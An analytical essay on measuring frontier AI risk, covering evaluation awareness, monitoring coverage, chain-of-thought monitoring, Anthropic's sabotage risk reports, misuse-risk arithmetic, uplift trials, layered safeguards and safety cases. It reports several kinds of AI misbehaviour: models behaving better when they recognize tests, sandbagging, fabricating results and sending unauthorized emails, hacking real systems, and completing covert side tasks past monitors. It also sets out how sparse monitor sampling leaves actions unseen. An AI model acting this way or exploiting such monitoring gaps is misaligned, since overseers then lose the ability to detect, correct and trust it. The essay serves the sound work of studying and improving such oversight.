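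Such failures prove that the tendency exists under some conditions. The failure rate is harder to use, because it depends on how hard the researchers tried to provoke them. A model that fails 30 percent of the time in a scenario designed to provoke failure might fail once in a million ordinary office tasks. A clean result can understate the risk, because it doesn't cover situations that nobody thought to test. Qureshi describes research by Owain Evans on models that pass standard safety tests but have hidden triggers, such as a mention of the sea, that evaluators don't know to test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that short tests may also miss what a model does when it has long-term goals, conflicting instructions or repeated interactions with a user.

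Developers try to cover more situations by automating audits. Another AI model invents the scenarios, plays the user, simulates the software tools, and often grades the result. Anthropic tested this approach on models that its researchers had deliberately made to misbehave, and reported the results in its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. Working alone, the automated auditor found the problem in 7 of 10 cases where researchers had instructed a model to show some odd behavior. One of its three misses was a model that quietly underperformed at research, which is easy to mistake for a lack of ability. The auditor also rated four subtly misaligned models as less well aligned than their normal counterparts. In another exercise, a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, without flagging either of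 two harmless ones.

These scores are good, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behavior. Anthropic made an extensive effort to hide the bad trait in only one of its major exercises. Human investigators found it, but that model was much weaker than Opus 4.6. The results therefore show mainly that audits can catch misbehavior that is fairly easy to see. A Claude model grading another Claude model may also overlook the same things. Anthropic's staff spent tens of hours reading transcripts themselves and found few important problems that the audits had missed, though they read only a handful of transcripts from one of the other tests.

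### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the maintenance agent behaves well only when it suspects a test, its 1,000 clean trials are weak evidence of how it behaves at work. Anthropic calls this the biggest challenge in its alignment assessments. Opus 4.6 wrote explicitly about whether it was being tested or trained about as often as Opus 4.5 did, and this had a moderate effect on its behavior, mainly on its willingness to go along with harmful instructions. Counting explicit remarks probably underestimates evaluation awareness, since a model can respond to signs of a test without writing about them.

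Anthropic responded by making the tests more realistic and by interfering with the model's ability to recognize them. It used the real instructions and tools from Claude Code, its programming product, based some scenarios on its employees' work, and filtered out unconvincing turns. Its researchers also looked for patterns in the model's internal activity that accompany the belief that it is being tested, and suppressed them, a technique called steering. They ran most of the important evaluations with and without steering. If the model behaves equally well both ways, recognizing the test probably wasn't the reason for its good behavior, provided the researchers found the right patterns.

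By August 2026, Anthropic held that evaluation awareness only partially undermines its assessments. Reviewing that month's Risk Report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objects that it undermines them much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. This seems right, and some invented numbers show how much it matters. Suppose a new model has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous and a safe model always passes the tests. If a dangerous model would pass only 10 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 0.2 percent. If a dangerous model would usually recognize the tests and pass 80 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 1.6 percent. Developers can't use experiments on well-behaved models to find out which case applies.

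Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, disclosed that July, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after a misconfigured test environment left them connected to the internet. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 recognized that its next action would be a real attack if its environment was real, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. A model that strongly expects to be tested may therefore behave worse in the real world than its developer would predict.

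### Records of real work

Developers can avoid some of this artificiality by studying what the model does for real users. Employees normally use a new model first, and Anthropic had an automated monitor review at least a tenth of most employees' prompts to Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. Staff also report odd behavior themselves. Pilot use can reveal a behavior without a scenario writer having to think of it in advance. At Anthropic, it showed that Opus 4.6 could be aggressive in acquiring authentication tokens, which give access to other systems.

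Internal review misses activity outside the monitored tools, and it provides little evidence about opportunities that rarely come up in employees' daily work. Anthropic did not test its automatic monitors end to end for Opus 4.6, and it put only modest effort into checking how reliably employees report problems. The computer security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists the coverage that Anthropic later disclosed. Monitors read all the reasoning-based responses from common agent software, a quarter of the consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2 percent of other traffic involving tools, and about 0.02 percent of the rest. If a monitor samples 0.2 percent of requests at random, a model could send almost 350 incriminating requests before the monitor had an even chance of reading one. An incident usually involves many requests, which makes detection more likely,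 but a monitor could easily miss a single bad action.

Developers can also test a new model on past conversations with customers. They remove the older model's last answer from a conversation and let the new model answer instead. Because a real person wrote the request, the new model has few clues that it is being tested. The method works best for chat. In a long task with tools, the new model may take a step that the older one didn't, and the record then contains no response to that step. The developer has to simulate one, which makes the test artificial again. Past conversations also reflect the jobs that people trusted an older model to do, which probably offered fewer chances to cause serious harm.

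Anthropic analyzed conversations from a pilot release of Opus 4.6 to outside users who had agreed to share their data. It found moderate differences from Opus 4.5, which varied with the method of analysis, and no significant surprises. This was live use rather than a replay, so the model's own actions shaped each conversation. But users who volunteer their data may differ from those who don't, and someone with a sensitive or illegal project is unlikely to volunteer.

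### Inside the model, and in its written reasoning

Interpretability researchers can also look for dangerous goals in the model's internal activity, which would help most with a model that behaves well only in tests. For Opus 4.6, they spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation. Anthropic thinks they would probably have found misaligned goals that were active in many kinds of situation, but doesn't expect them to have found goals that appear only in situations they didn't study. Behavioral tests have the same limitation, so the two methods are less independent than they look.

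A monitor can check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs of a harmful plan. Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model's written reasoning gives a complete picture, since earlier studies found that models leave out unflattering information. It relies instead on the weaker claim that Opus 4.6 can't use information in long step-by-step reasoning without writing it down, and argues that a complicated plan for sabotage would need many such steps.

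Two experiments at least partly support this claim. In the first, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. If it had been hiding information in its exact choice of words, the paraphrase should have hurt its performance. In the second, researchers replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler, such as a counting sequence. The model still gained slightly from the filler, so it can do some useful work that leaves no readable trace. Anthropic believes this work can't proceed in steps that build on each other and is much weaker than ordinary reasoning.

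Training can make a model's reasoning less informative. If a company scores the reasoning and rewards text that looks harmless, the model may learn to produce such text without becoming less inclined to do harm. In February, Anthropic wrote that it didn't train Opus 4.6 in ways that would directly encourage its reasoning to look any particular way, though the model had learned from older models' transcripts, some of which reflected such incentives. The August Risk Report includes a section on this problem, which thezvi summarizes as saying that the reasoning was exposed to grading pressure "quite a lot". CSIS warns that studying written reasoning may be a fragile tool. Developers have a strong interest in keeping it useful, but they may find it hard to notice when it is failing, because reasoning that no longer reflects the model's thinking accurately can still be readable.

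### Anthropic's argument for Claude Opus 4.6

The *Sabotage Risk Report* combines most of this evidence in a single argument. Anthropic uses "sabotage" to mean that a model with powerful access inside an organization tampers with the organization's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models of summer 2025 in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, and METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed their work. Anthropic reached almost the same rating for Opus 4.6. Its *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, followed the same outline.

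Anthropic starts from what it would expect before any testing. Opus 4.5 was trained similarly and used widely, and it showed no sign of pursuing dangerous goals. Anthropic also had Opus 4.5 score each training environment from 0 to 100 for how strongly it might encourage a model to seek power. None scored above 18, although the grading failed for a few. When researchers deliberately tried to produce misaligned models, small changes to the usual training rarely produced consistent or subtle misalignment.

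The alignment assessment found that Opus 4.6 sometimes sent emails without permission and sometimes made up results when a tool failed. Anthropic attributes most of these failures to overeagerness to finish the assigned task, which would not require a hidden goal. It also argues that the model couldn't have concealed such a goal, because a model that still gets dates wrong and deletes files by accident would probably have revealed it somewhere in a large number of monitored interactions. Because the model is poor at long plans and at reasoning without writing out its steps, Anthropic expects fairly modest safeguards to catch it before it could cause a catastrophe.

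The argument is weaker for misalignment that appears only in unusual contexts. Anthropic assumes that some of this exists in Opus 4.6 and relies more on safeguards to contain it. It identifies eight routes to catastrophe and rates how much reassurance each factor provides:

| Route | The model's lack of propensity | Monitoring and related safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Underperforming broadly on safety research | Strong | Weak |
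| Sabotaging particular safety research | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hiding flaws in code to help future models | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupting future models' training data | Strong | Moderate |
| Copying itself out and operating independently | Moderate | Moderate |
| Running unauthorized inside the company | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Moderate | Moderate |
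| Distorting decisions in major governments | Strong | Weak |

For broad underperformance, the case depends almost entirely on propensity, because any single piece of poor work looks like an ordinary mistake. The route involving an unauthorized copy of the model inside the company seems the least well covered. Anthropic rates propensity as a moderate factor and monitoring as a weak one for this route, and lists no other significant factor, though it argues that the model's limited abilities help on every route.

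The main weakness of this evidence about propensity is that it depends on the model's limited capability. Anthropic trusts its alignment tests partly because Opus 4.6 isn't good enough to fool them. That reason would be weaker for a more capable model, even if its goals were just as harmless. In a test called SHADE-Arena, researchers told Opus 4.6 to complete a harmful side task while appearing to do only its main job. It succeeded 18 percent of the time with its reasoning monitored, a higher rate than recent models had reached. Anthropic replies that a model with this success rate would still almost certainly get caught if it tried repeatedly. That is plausible at 18 percent but would be much less plausible at 90 percent. Anthropic itself warns against using this kind of argument to claim in advance that all its future models will be safe.

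### From "very low" to "low"

Within two months, Anthropic had to apply the argument to a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, kept the risk rating at "very low" but said the risk was higher than before. Three days later, Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. In August it raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

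Incidents have an advantage over tests because the situation was real. But they only count as evidence if someone notices them. By Anthropic's account, the earliest of the three break-ins happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Staff began searching the records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. thezvi points out that the models had had unintended internet access 141,006 times by then, and asks whether Anthropic would notice a misaligned model.

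An incident can also be hard to interpret. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Neither logging nor automated monitoring covered the agent, so staff found out only because of the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, which would make this a failure of competence rather than misalignment, but it has no monitoring record to check this against.

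An incident at the UK AI Security Institute did the most to change the rating. According to the same post, the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models in late July, with normal safeguards off and internet access deliberately provided. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real targets, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts when it published its rating.

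The August report also reorganized the argument, which now begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. Anthropic accepts that several later claims would fail if this one were false. The report then divides the risk into misalignment Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that affects most situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in some. For each kind, it multiplies the probability that the misalignment occurs, the harm it would then cause, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Anthropic rates these terms in words such as "low" and "very low" instead of numbers. It concludes, in a passage thezvi reproduces, that the claims support "very low", but that it chose "low" because of increased uncertainty.

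*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* treats the higher rating as a precaution that the formal reasoning doesn't require. But under Anthropic's own definition, the estimate should include uncertainty about whether the argument is sound. Suppose Anthropic is 90 percent confident that its argument is sound and the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the argument is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the figure from the argument alone. If the incidents made a flaw in the argument more likely, the expected harm did go up.

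The "low" rating also has no numerical range, so a reader can't tell whether the step up from "very low" means twice the risk or a hundred times. thezvi notes that Anthropic rates one part of the total, the risk that someone deliberately engineers misalignment, as "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall rating had to be at least "low", whatever the other evidence showed. The rating is best read as a summary of Anthropic's judgment, including its confidence in its own evidence. The monitoring rates and incident reports are more useful to outsiders, who can check later reports against them.

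Anthropic responded to the incidents at the end of August by starting an in-depth analysis. It also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

### Attacks that nobody requested

The institute's July runs also show that incidents are hard to turn into a measure of propensity. About 8 percent of the runs included an unauthorized action against a real target, which is strong evidence that models without their usual safeguards have this tendency. In the most serious case, a model attempted a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people rely on. Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorized actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, but these counts don't show how much more inclined Mythos 5 is to attack. Many of the 17 could have come from one persistent run, and the comparison also depends on how often the institute ran each model.

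Counting only completed attacks would not distinguish a model's propensity to attack from its capability. Suppose a new model completes an unrequested attack in 40 percent of runs and an older one does so in 10 percent. Both might have started an attack in 40 percent of runs, with the new model finishing every attack it started and the older one finishing a quarter. The new model would then be more capable but no more inclined to attack. To measure propensity separately, testers would need to report attempts as well as completed attacks.

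The July runs are evidence about inherent risk because the safeguards were off. To estimate residual risk, a developer would need to know how often its classifiers stop an attack that the model starts on its own, which is a different task from blocking a user's harmful request.

A failed test is easier to act on than a passed one. If a model seriously exceeds its instructions during testing, its developer can conclude that it isn't ready for release without having to show that the scenarios covered every situation or that the model took them for real.

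Withholding a model from the public doesn't remove the risk of sabotage if employees still use it. Anthropic expects a substantial share of that risk to come from use inside the company, where a model is likely to get powerful access first. Its strongest model in the August report, known only as Model 2, is restricted to internal use.

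## Turning the evidence into an estimate of remaining risk

Testing can show that a jailbreak takes six hours to find, or that an agent behaves well in 1,000 trials. Google's rule concerns how much more likely harm becomes once people outside the company can use the model. To estimate this from test results, a developer also needs facts about the world, such as how many people want to build a biological weapon, how often they would fail without help, and how many people would die if one of them succeeded.

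### The arithmetic of an attack

For a single kind of attack, the expected harm per year is the number of people who try, multiplied by the chance that each succeeds, multiplied by the harm from a success. Releasing a model can raise the number of attempts and the chance of success. Safeguards return some of the attackers to the chance they would have had without the model. The increase in expected harm from a release is therefore

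N₁ × [s × p₀ + (1 − s) × p₁] × H − N₀ × p₀ × H

where N₀ and N₁ are the yearly attempts before and after the release, p₀ is the chance of success without the model, p₁ is the chance with the unguarded model, s is the share of attackers whom the safeguards stop from getting useful help, and H is the harm from one success.

Suppose 100 people attempt an attack each year, and each has a 0.2 percent chance of success without the model and a 1 percent chance with it unguarded. (These figures are invented and far too high for biological weapons, since they imply a successful attack every five years even without AI.) We would expect 0.2 successes a year without the model and 1 with it, so an unguarded release adds 0.8. Now suppose safeguards keep 90 of the 100 attackers at a 0.2 percent chance. Those 90 account for 0.18 expected successes and the other 10 for 0.1, or 0.28 together. The release now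 adds 0.08, a tenth of the unguarded figure.

This estimate assumes that the release doesn't change how many people try. A model with a reputation for being good at biology may attract people who would never have started. If attempts rise to 150 and the safeguards still stop 90 percent of people from getting the model's help, we would expect 0.42 successes a year. That is an increase of 0.22, nearly three times the increase with 100 attempts. Better filters would only partly solve this. Even if the safeguards stopped everyone from getting help, 150 attempts at 0.2 percent would produce 0.3 successes. That increase of 0.1 is still larger than the increase from 100 attempts with safeguards that stop 90 percent. Red-teaming can't reveal this effect, because the number of attempts depends on what people believe about the model before they use it.

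Real threat models also contain more than one route to harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) handles this for biological misuse with an attack tree, a diagram that splits an attack into alternative paths. The expected harm is calculated by multiplying the probability of each end point of the tree by the harm it would cause, then adding the results. The paths are kept separate because a rare one can account for most of the risk. If one path has a 10 percent yearly chance of killing 100 people and another has a 0.1 percent yearly chance of killing 100,000, the expected deaths are 10 a year from the first and 100 a year from the second. A developer who tested safeguards only against the more likely path would have covered one eleventh of the risk.

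### What past attacks can tell a developer

Estimates of the number of attempts and the harm per success should ideally come from past attacks, but there have been few. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella. About 750 people fell ill and nobody died. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with plenty of money and some trained scientists, sprayed anthrax bacteria in Tokyo in 1993 and caused no known deaths, though it later killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas. Anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefense laboratory had sent them. None of these attackers was a lone novice, and their attacks came nowhere near killing thousands.

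A novice's chance of success without AI seems very small, since even experienced groups mostly failed. The number of novices who have tried is much harder to estimate, because someone who gives up after a month leaves no record. There could have been 1,000 attempts a year with almost no chance of success, or 10 with a slightly better chance, and either could have produced no successes. If a model without safeguards then raised the chance to 1 percent per attempt, we would expect 10 successes a year in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

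The record provides even less evidence about the size of the harm. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which includes thousands of deaths or grave injuries, sets a minimum for H but not an average. An attack with a contagious pathogen might kill a few thousand people or many millions, so the choice of H could change the final estimate more than any improvement in the safeguards would.

Cyberattacks happen often, which makes a baseline easier to build. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first models the risk without AI, dividing each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. It then adjusts the factors in each scenario using indicators of what AI can do, including scores on hacking benchmarks. It combines these factors in a Bayesian network, which maps how the probability of each event depends on others, and draws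 many random samples to produce a range of possible outcomes instead of a single figure. Translating benchmark scores to real attacks still requires estimates, some from people and some from language models.

### Novices in a laboratory

Researchers can't ethically test how often novices succeed in building weapons, but they can test whether AI helps novices learn the laboratory skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to work alone on five tasks. Together, the tasks resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus standing in for a dangerous one. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the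 internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off. The people assessing the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main test was whether a participant could complete all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

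This result gives no sign of uplift, but nine successes are too few to rule out a large effect in either direction. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the other group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut a novice's chances to about a quarter or raised them more than two and a half times. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have detected the effect only about 36 percent of the time.

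The more detailed results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than the one they had planned, because they added it in response to how few people had finished.

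Small gains on each task could compound into a large gain on a whole project. If five tasks each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, independently of one another, completing all five would become almost six times as likely. The trial shows no sign of such compounding, since the same analysis gave a ratio of only 1.32 for the core sequence.

The classifiers were off, so the trial is evidence about inherent risk. It gives a developer only a rough idea of p₀ and p₁. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine the steps into one project. But he could work for longer than eight weeks, and today's models are stronger than those of mid-2025. The participants may also have used the models badly. Those who used them more were no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against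 treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The most useful finding for estimating risk may be how inaccurate the forecasts were. In a companion survey, subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, expected 12 percent of novices to complete the core tasks without AI and 27 percent with it. They overestimated success without AI nearly twofold and success with AI about fivefold. These errors happened to be on the cautious side, but the researchers also underestimated novices on one task. They had expected growing cells to be hard for people without a teacher, and more than half of the group without AI managed it. Experts' guesses about novices can evidently be far too high or far too low, and the best available method for estimating misuse risk uses many such guesses.

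### From red-team hours to added risk

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show how a developer could use what they call an "uplift model" to convert red-team results into a figure for added risk. The model frames everything in terms of time. Their attacker is a novice with less than $30,000, and they count only attempts he spends more than two weeks on.

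A curve, p(t), gives the attacker's chance of success after he has worked for time t. A separate distribution, f(t), describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. Averaging the curve over this distribution gives the chance of success for a typical attempt. The yearly risk R is this average multiplied by a, the number of attempts per year, and D, the damage per success:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

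The developer first calculates R for a world without the model, using experts' estimates of how quickly a novice would progress with books and the internet. It then draws the curve for the unguarded model. This curve should rise faster because good answers save the novice time.

Next, the red team tries to get the safeguarded model to answer a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to know. The developer records how much time the testers lose to the safeguards, and adds this time to the unguarded curve, which moves each point to the right:

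p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number an attacker makes per week, and E(r) is the number of weeks he loses in getting r requests past the safeguards. Suppose an attacker with the unguarded model makes 10 requests a week and has a 1 percent chance of success after 20 weeks, when he has made 200. If he needs an extra 30 weeks to get 200 requests past the safeguards, he reaches a 1 percent chance only after 50 weeks. If just one attacker in ten would persist for 50 weeks, the other nine stop at some lower point on the curve. The developer recalculates R from the shifted curve and subtracts the risk without the model to get the risk that the safeguarded model adds.

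Applied literally, the equation can shift the curve too far. Very strong safeguards would push it below the curve for no AI, and the developer would appear to have made the world safer than if the model didn't exist. That would be realistic only if a novice kept trying to get past the filters when he could use a library instead. A cautious developer would not let the curve with safeguards fall below the curve for no AI. My invented example has that limit built in, because a blocked attacker goes back to 0.2 percent.

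The table lists the inputs that Clymer and colleagues use and where each comes from.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Expert estimate |
| Damage per successful attempt | Expert estimate |
| Time attackers are willing to spend | Expert estimate |
| Chance of success without AI, by time spent | Expert estimate |
| Chance of success with the unguarded model, by time spent | Expert estimate based on capability tests |
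| Dangerous requests an attacker makes per week | Expert estimate based on capability tests |
| Time lost to safeguards | Red-team measurement, extrapolated |

Only the last row comes mainly from measurement, and it too involves some judgment. Constant bans would slow the red team and make the results erratic, so the developer doesn't enforce them. Instead, it tells the testers when they would have lost their accounts and adds the time a separate team needs to open new ones. Experts then adjust that time for illegal methods the testers can't use.

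Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error would overstate the risk. This is difficult for the assumption that a release leaves the number of attempts unchanged. In the invented example, a developer might try to be careful by using 150 attempts instead of 100. But the published equations use the same number for the risk with the model and the risk without it, so they give an increase of 0.12. If the release itself causes the extra 50 attempts, the true increase is 0.22. A conservative estimate would need different numbers of attempts before and after release, which the equations don't allow.

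They also assume that the model affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. A model that helped someone choose a deadlier weapon would raise D, but the calculation would not include that increase.

A model based on time has the clear advantage that it can estimate how quickly risk would rise if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak becomes available to everyone. With their example settings, the yearly risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit, because attackers still had a lot of work to do. A developer that could repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would act in time. The simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, so the real margin might be shorter. If an attack takes only a few days, a one-month response would be far too slow,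 and Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem.

### Layers that fail together

So far, s has been a single number, but developers use several safeguards at once. For its stronger models, Anthropic combines real-time classifiers with later review of conversations, access controls, a bounty for jailbreaks and rapid repairs. OpenAI explained in November 2026 that safeguards are layered so that if one fails, others can prevent the harm, limit it or alert staff.

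Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates gives the correct combined rate only if the failures are independent, so that getting past one layer makes an attacker no more likely to get past the next. For example, if a refusal-trained model, a classifier and an account monitor each let through 10 percent of attempts and their failures are independent, all three together would let through 0.1 percent.

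Suppose instead that 1 percent of attempts defeat all three layers for the same reason, and that the layers fail independently for the rest. About 1.1 percent of attempts then get through, eleven times the share found by multiplying the layers' failure rates. If the unguarded model would add 0.8 successes a year, the safeguarded model would add about one every 114 years, compared with one every 1,250 years if all the failures were independent.

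Layers can share a weakness in many ways. A developer may train its classifier and its monitor on similar examples, so that an unusually phrased request gets past both. One faulty software update could disable several protections at once. Anthropic exempts some manually vetted customers from its classifiers. Someone who took over such an account might face no classifier and also look trustworthy to the staff who review the records.

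Improving the individual layers does little to fix a weakness they all share. If each layer in the example let through 5 percent of attempts instead of 10, independent failures would fall to about 0.01 percent, but the 1 percent of attempts that beat every layer would still get through. A fourth layer that worked on a different principle, such as a check on who buys laboratory materials, would help much more.

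A developer can measure the overlap by attacking the whole system and reporting how many of the attacks that beat the first layer also beat the others. Switching protections off to test each one separately, as OpenAI did for the UK AI Security Institute, helps testers find weaknesses, but they can't simply multiply the results to estimate how often attacks would beat the whole system. Clymer and colleagues' method avoids part of this problem because its testers face the refusals and the classifiers together.

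### An argument around the number

An estimate of remaining risk is only as good as the reasons for believing its inputs, and a safety case has to set out those reasons. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as defensible arguments. Good test results alone don't make a safety case, because someone still has to explain why they mean that the system is safe.

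*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope describes the system and the conditions of its use. The objectives define "safe enough", for example as a chance below 1 in 10 million per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The arguments connect the evidence to those objectives, and the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

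A limit of 1 in 10 million would be very hard to meet with the methods available. Safeguards that cut the added risk a thousandfold would be enough only if the model without safeguards added a risk of less than 1 in 10,000 per year, and a developer would have to rely mostly on experts to estimate that risk.

Clymer and colleagues give an example of such an argument. Its main claim is that the AI assistant doesn't increase a certain class of risk beyond a threshold. The developer has to show that the model can add significant risk only by helping novices along one known route, that the safeguards and repair procedures keep the risk from this route below the threshold, and that the safeguards will stay in place. Each of these claims depends on smaller ones. For instance, the red team has to be more skilled than the attackers, and its members should own no shares in the company, because shareholders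 would profit from a release.

Writing the argument out like this helps a reviewer find its weak points. In this example, several important claims are supported only by "expert assessment", including the claim that the test requests represent what an attacker would ask. Writing out the argument also shows how many claims must all be true. If a safety case needs ten independent claims and each is 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 percent. If any of them is false, the developer has not shown that the model is safe, although this doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

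Companies in industries such as energy and transportation began writing safety cases after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, they had mainly followed fixed design rules, which gave them little reason to examine the safety of a whole system. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence for this. Critics argue that safety cases create false assurance because a good one is very difficult to write and difficult to review. A company that has already decided to release a product may well treat the safety case as a writing exercise.

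AI developers have further to go than those industries, as OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 when it called safety cases an aspiration. An aircraft manufacturer can use the failure records of many similar parts, while the developer of a new model has mostly records of weaker models. The Indian Express noted that OpenAI's guidelines for training runs didn't cover internal or external deployment. In November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced, but it could have such a process and still be far from aviation's standard.

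### The dispute over numbers

Anthropic mostly avoids numbers for the final estimate. In February 2026, it rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel ones as low with substantial uncertainty. These ratings, like the sabotage ratings, have no numerical ranges, so someone who expects a release to increase attempts by 50% can't tell whether "very low" should become "low".

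Numbers make the disagreement easy to locate. Two people who get 0.08 and 0.22 from the invented example can see that they differ only about how many people will try. Clymer and colleagues make a similar case for their method, which they call a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters. They think an uncertain model is usually more helpful than none.

The opposing worry is that numbers make guesses look like measurements. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues this about estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but AI has never caused an extinction. Astronomers can partly calculate the risk from asteroids using physics, but nobody has a comparable theory for AI. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, which policymakers may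 mistake for the output of a tested method.

Some recent estimates support this criticism. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. The AI forecasters in a project involving Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 below 5 percent. Killing everyone would include killing a billion, so these estimates can't both be right, and waiting for the outcome is not a safe way to settle the disagreement. *We're all going to die?* accepts such percentages as long as everyone understands that they express confidence rather than odds like those of a lottery.

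The risk from our novice is easier to study than the risk of extinction, because researchers can run laboratory trials on some of the steps and red teams can attack the safeguards. The essay against extinction estimates limits its argument to extinction and says quantitative forecasts are good in general. But its criticism also applies to part of this calculation, because developers have no theory or long record for estimating how many people will try to build a weapon after a release.

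Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues for judging capability, likelihood and consequence separately, so that a terrifying outcome doesn't make up for weak evidence that it will happen. Breakthrough Journal similarly calls for examining the actual pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind "seemingly precise" claims. Both are good reasons to be suspicious of a single headline figure, and also to publish the calculation, since nobody can examine a company's assumptions if it says only that the risk is "low".

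A developer could reduce the guesswork by making predictions that it can check soon. Harford sees this as an advantage of Tetlock's project, which also covers smaller disasters that people can observe and learn from, such as the loss of a thousand lives. Before each test, a company's experts could predict how long the red team will need or how many novices will complete a task. Their record would show how much to trust them on questions that no test can answer. The forecasts for the laboratory trial were useful for this reason, even though they were wrong.

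The final estimate should be a range. Suppose each success in the invented example would kill 1,000 people, so 0.08 extra successes a year means 80 expected deaths a year. If the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success could each be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the result is uncertain by a factor of about seven, which gives a range of about 12 to 540 expected deaths a year.

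The comparison between the guarded and the unguarded model depends much less on these guesses. If the safeguards stop 90 percent of attackers and the number of attempts doesn't change, they remove 90 percent of the added risk, whether 10 people try each year or 1,000. A developer therefore has better grounds for claiming that its safeguards cut the added risk tenfold than for estimating the remaining risk, which Google's test depends on.

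## What a clean test record can and cannot show

The best result a safety test can produce is no failures. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in 1,000 random attacks, and our maintenance agent left the security monitor alone in all 1,000 trials. The true failure rates could still be above zero, and a developer estimating the remaining risk has to know how far above.

### The rule of three

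Suppose a system fails with the same probability p in every trial, and the outcome of one trial has no influence on the others. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 percent, the system has a 37 percent chance of passing 100 trials but only about a 0.004 percent chance of passing 1,000, so 1,000 clean trials practically rule out a rate of 1 percent. Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate that would produce a clean record 5 percent of the time:

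(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

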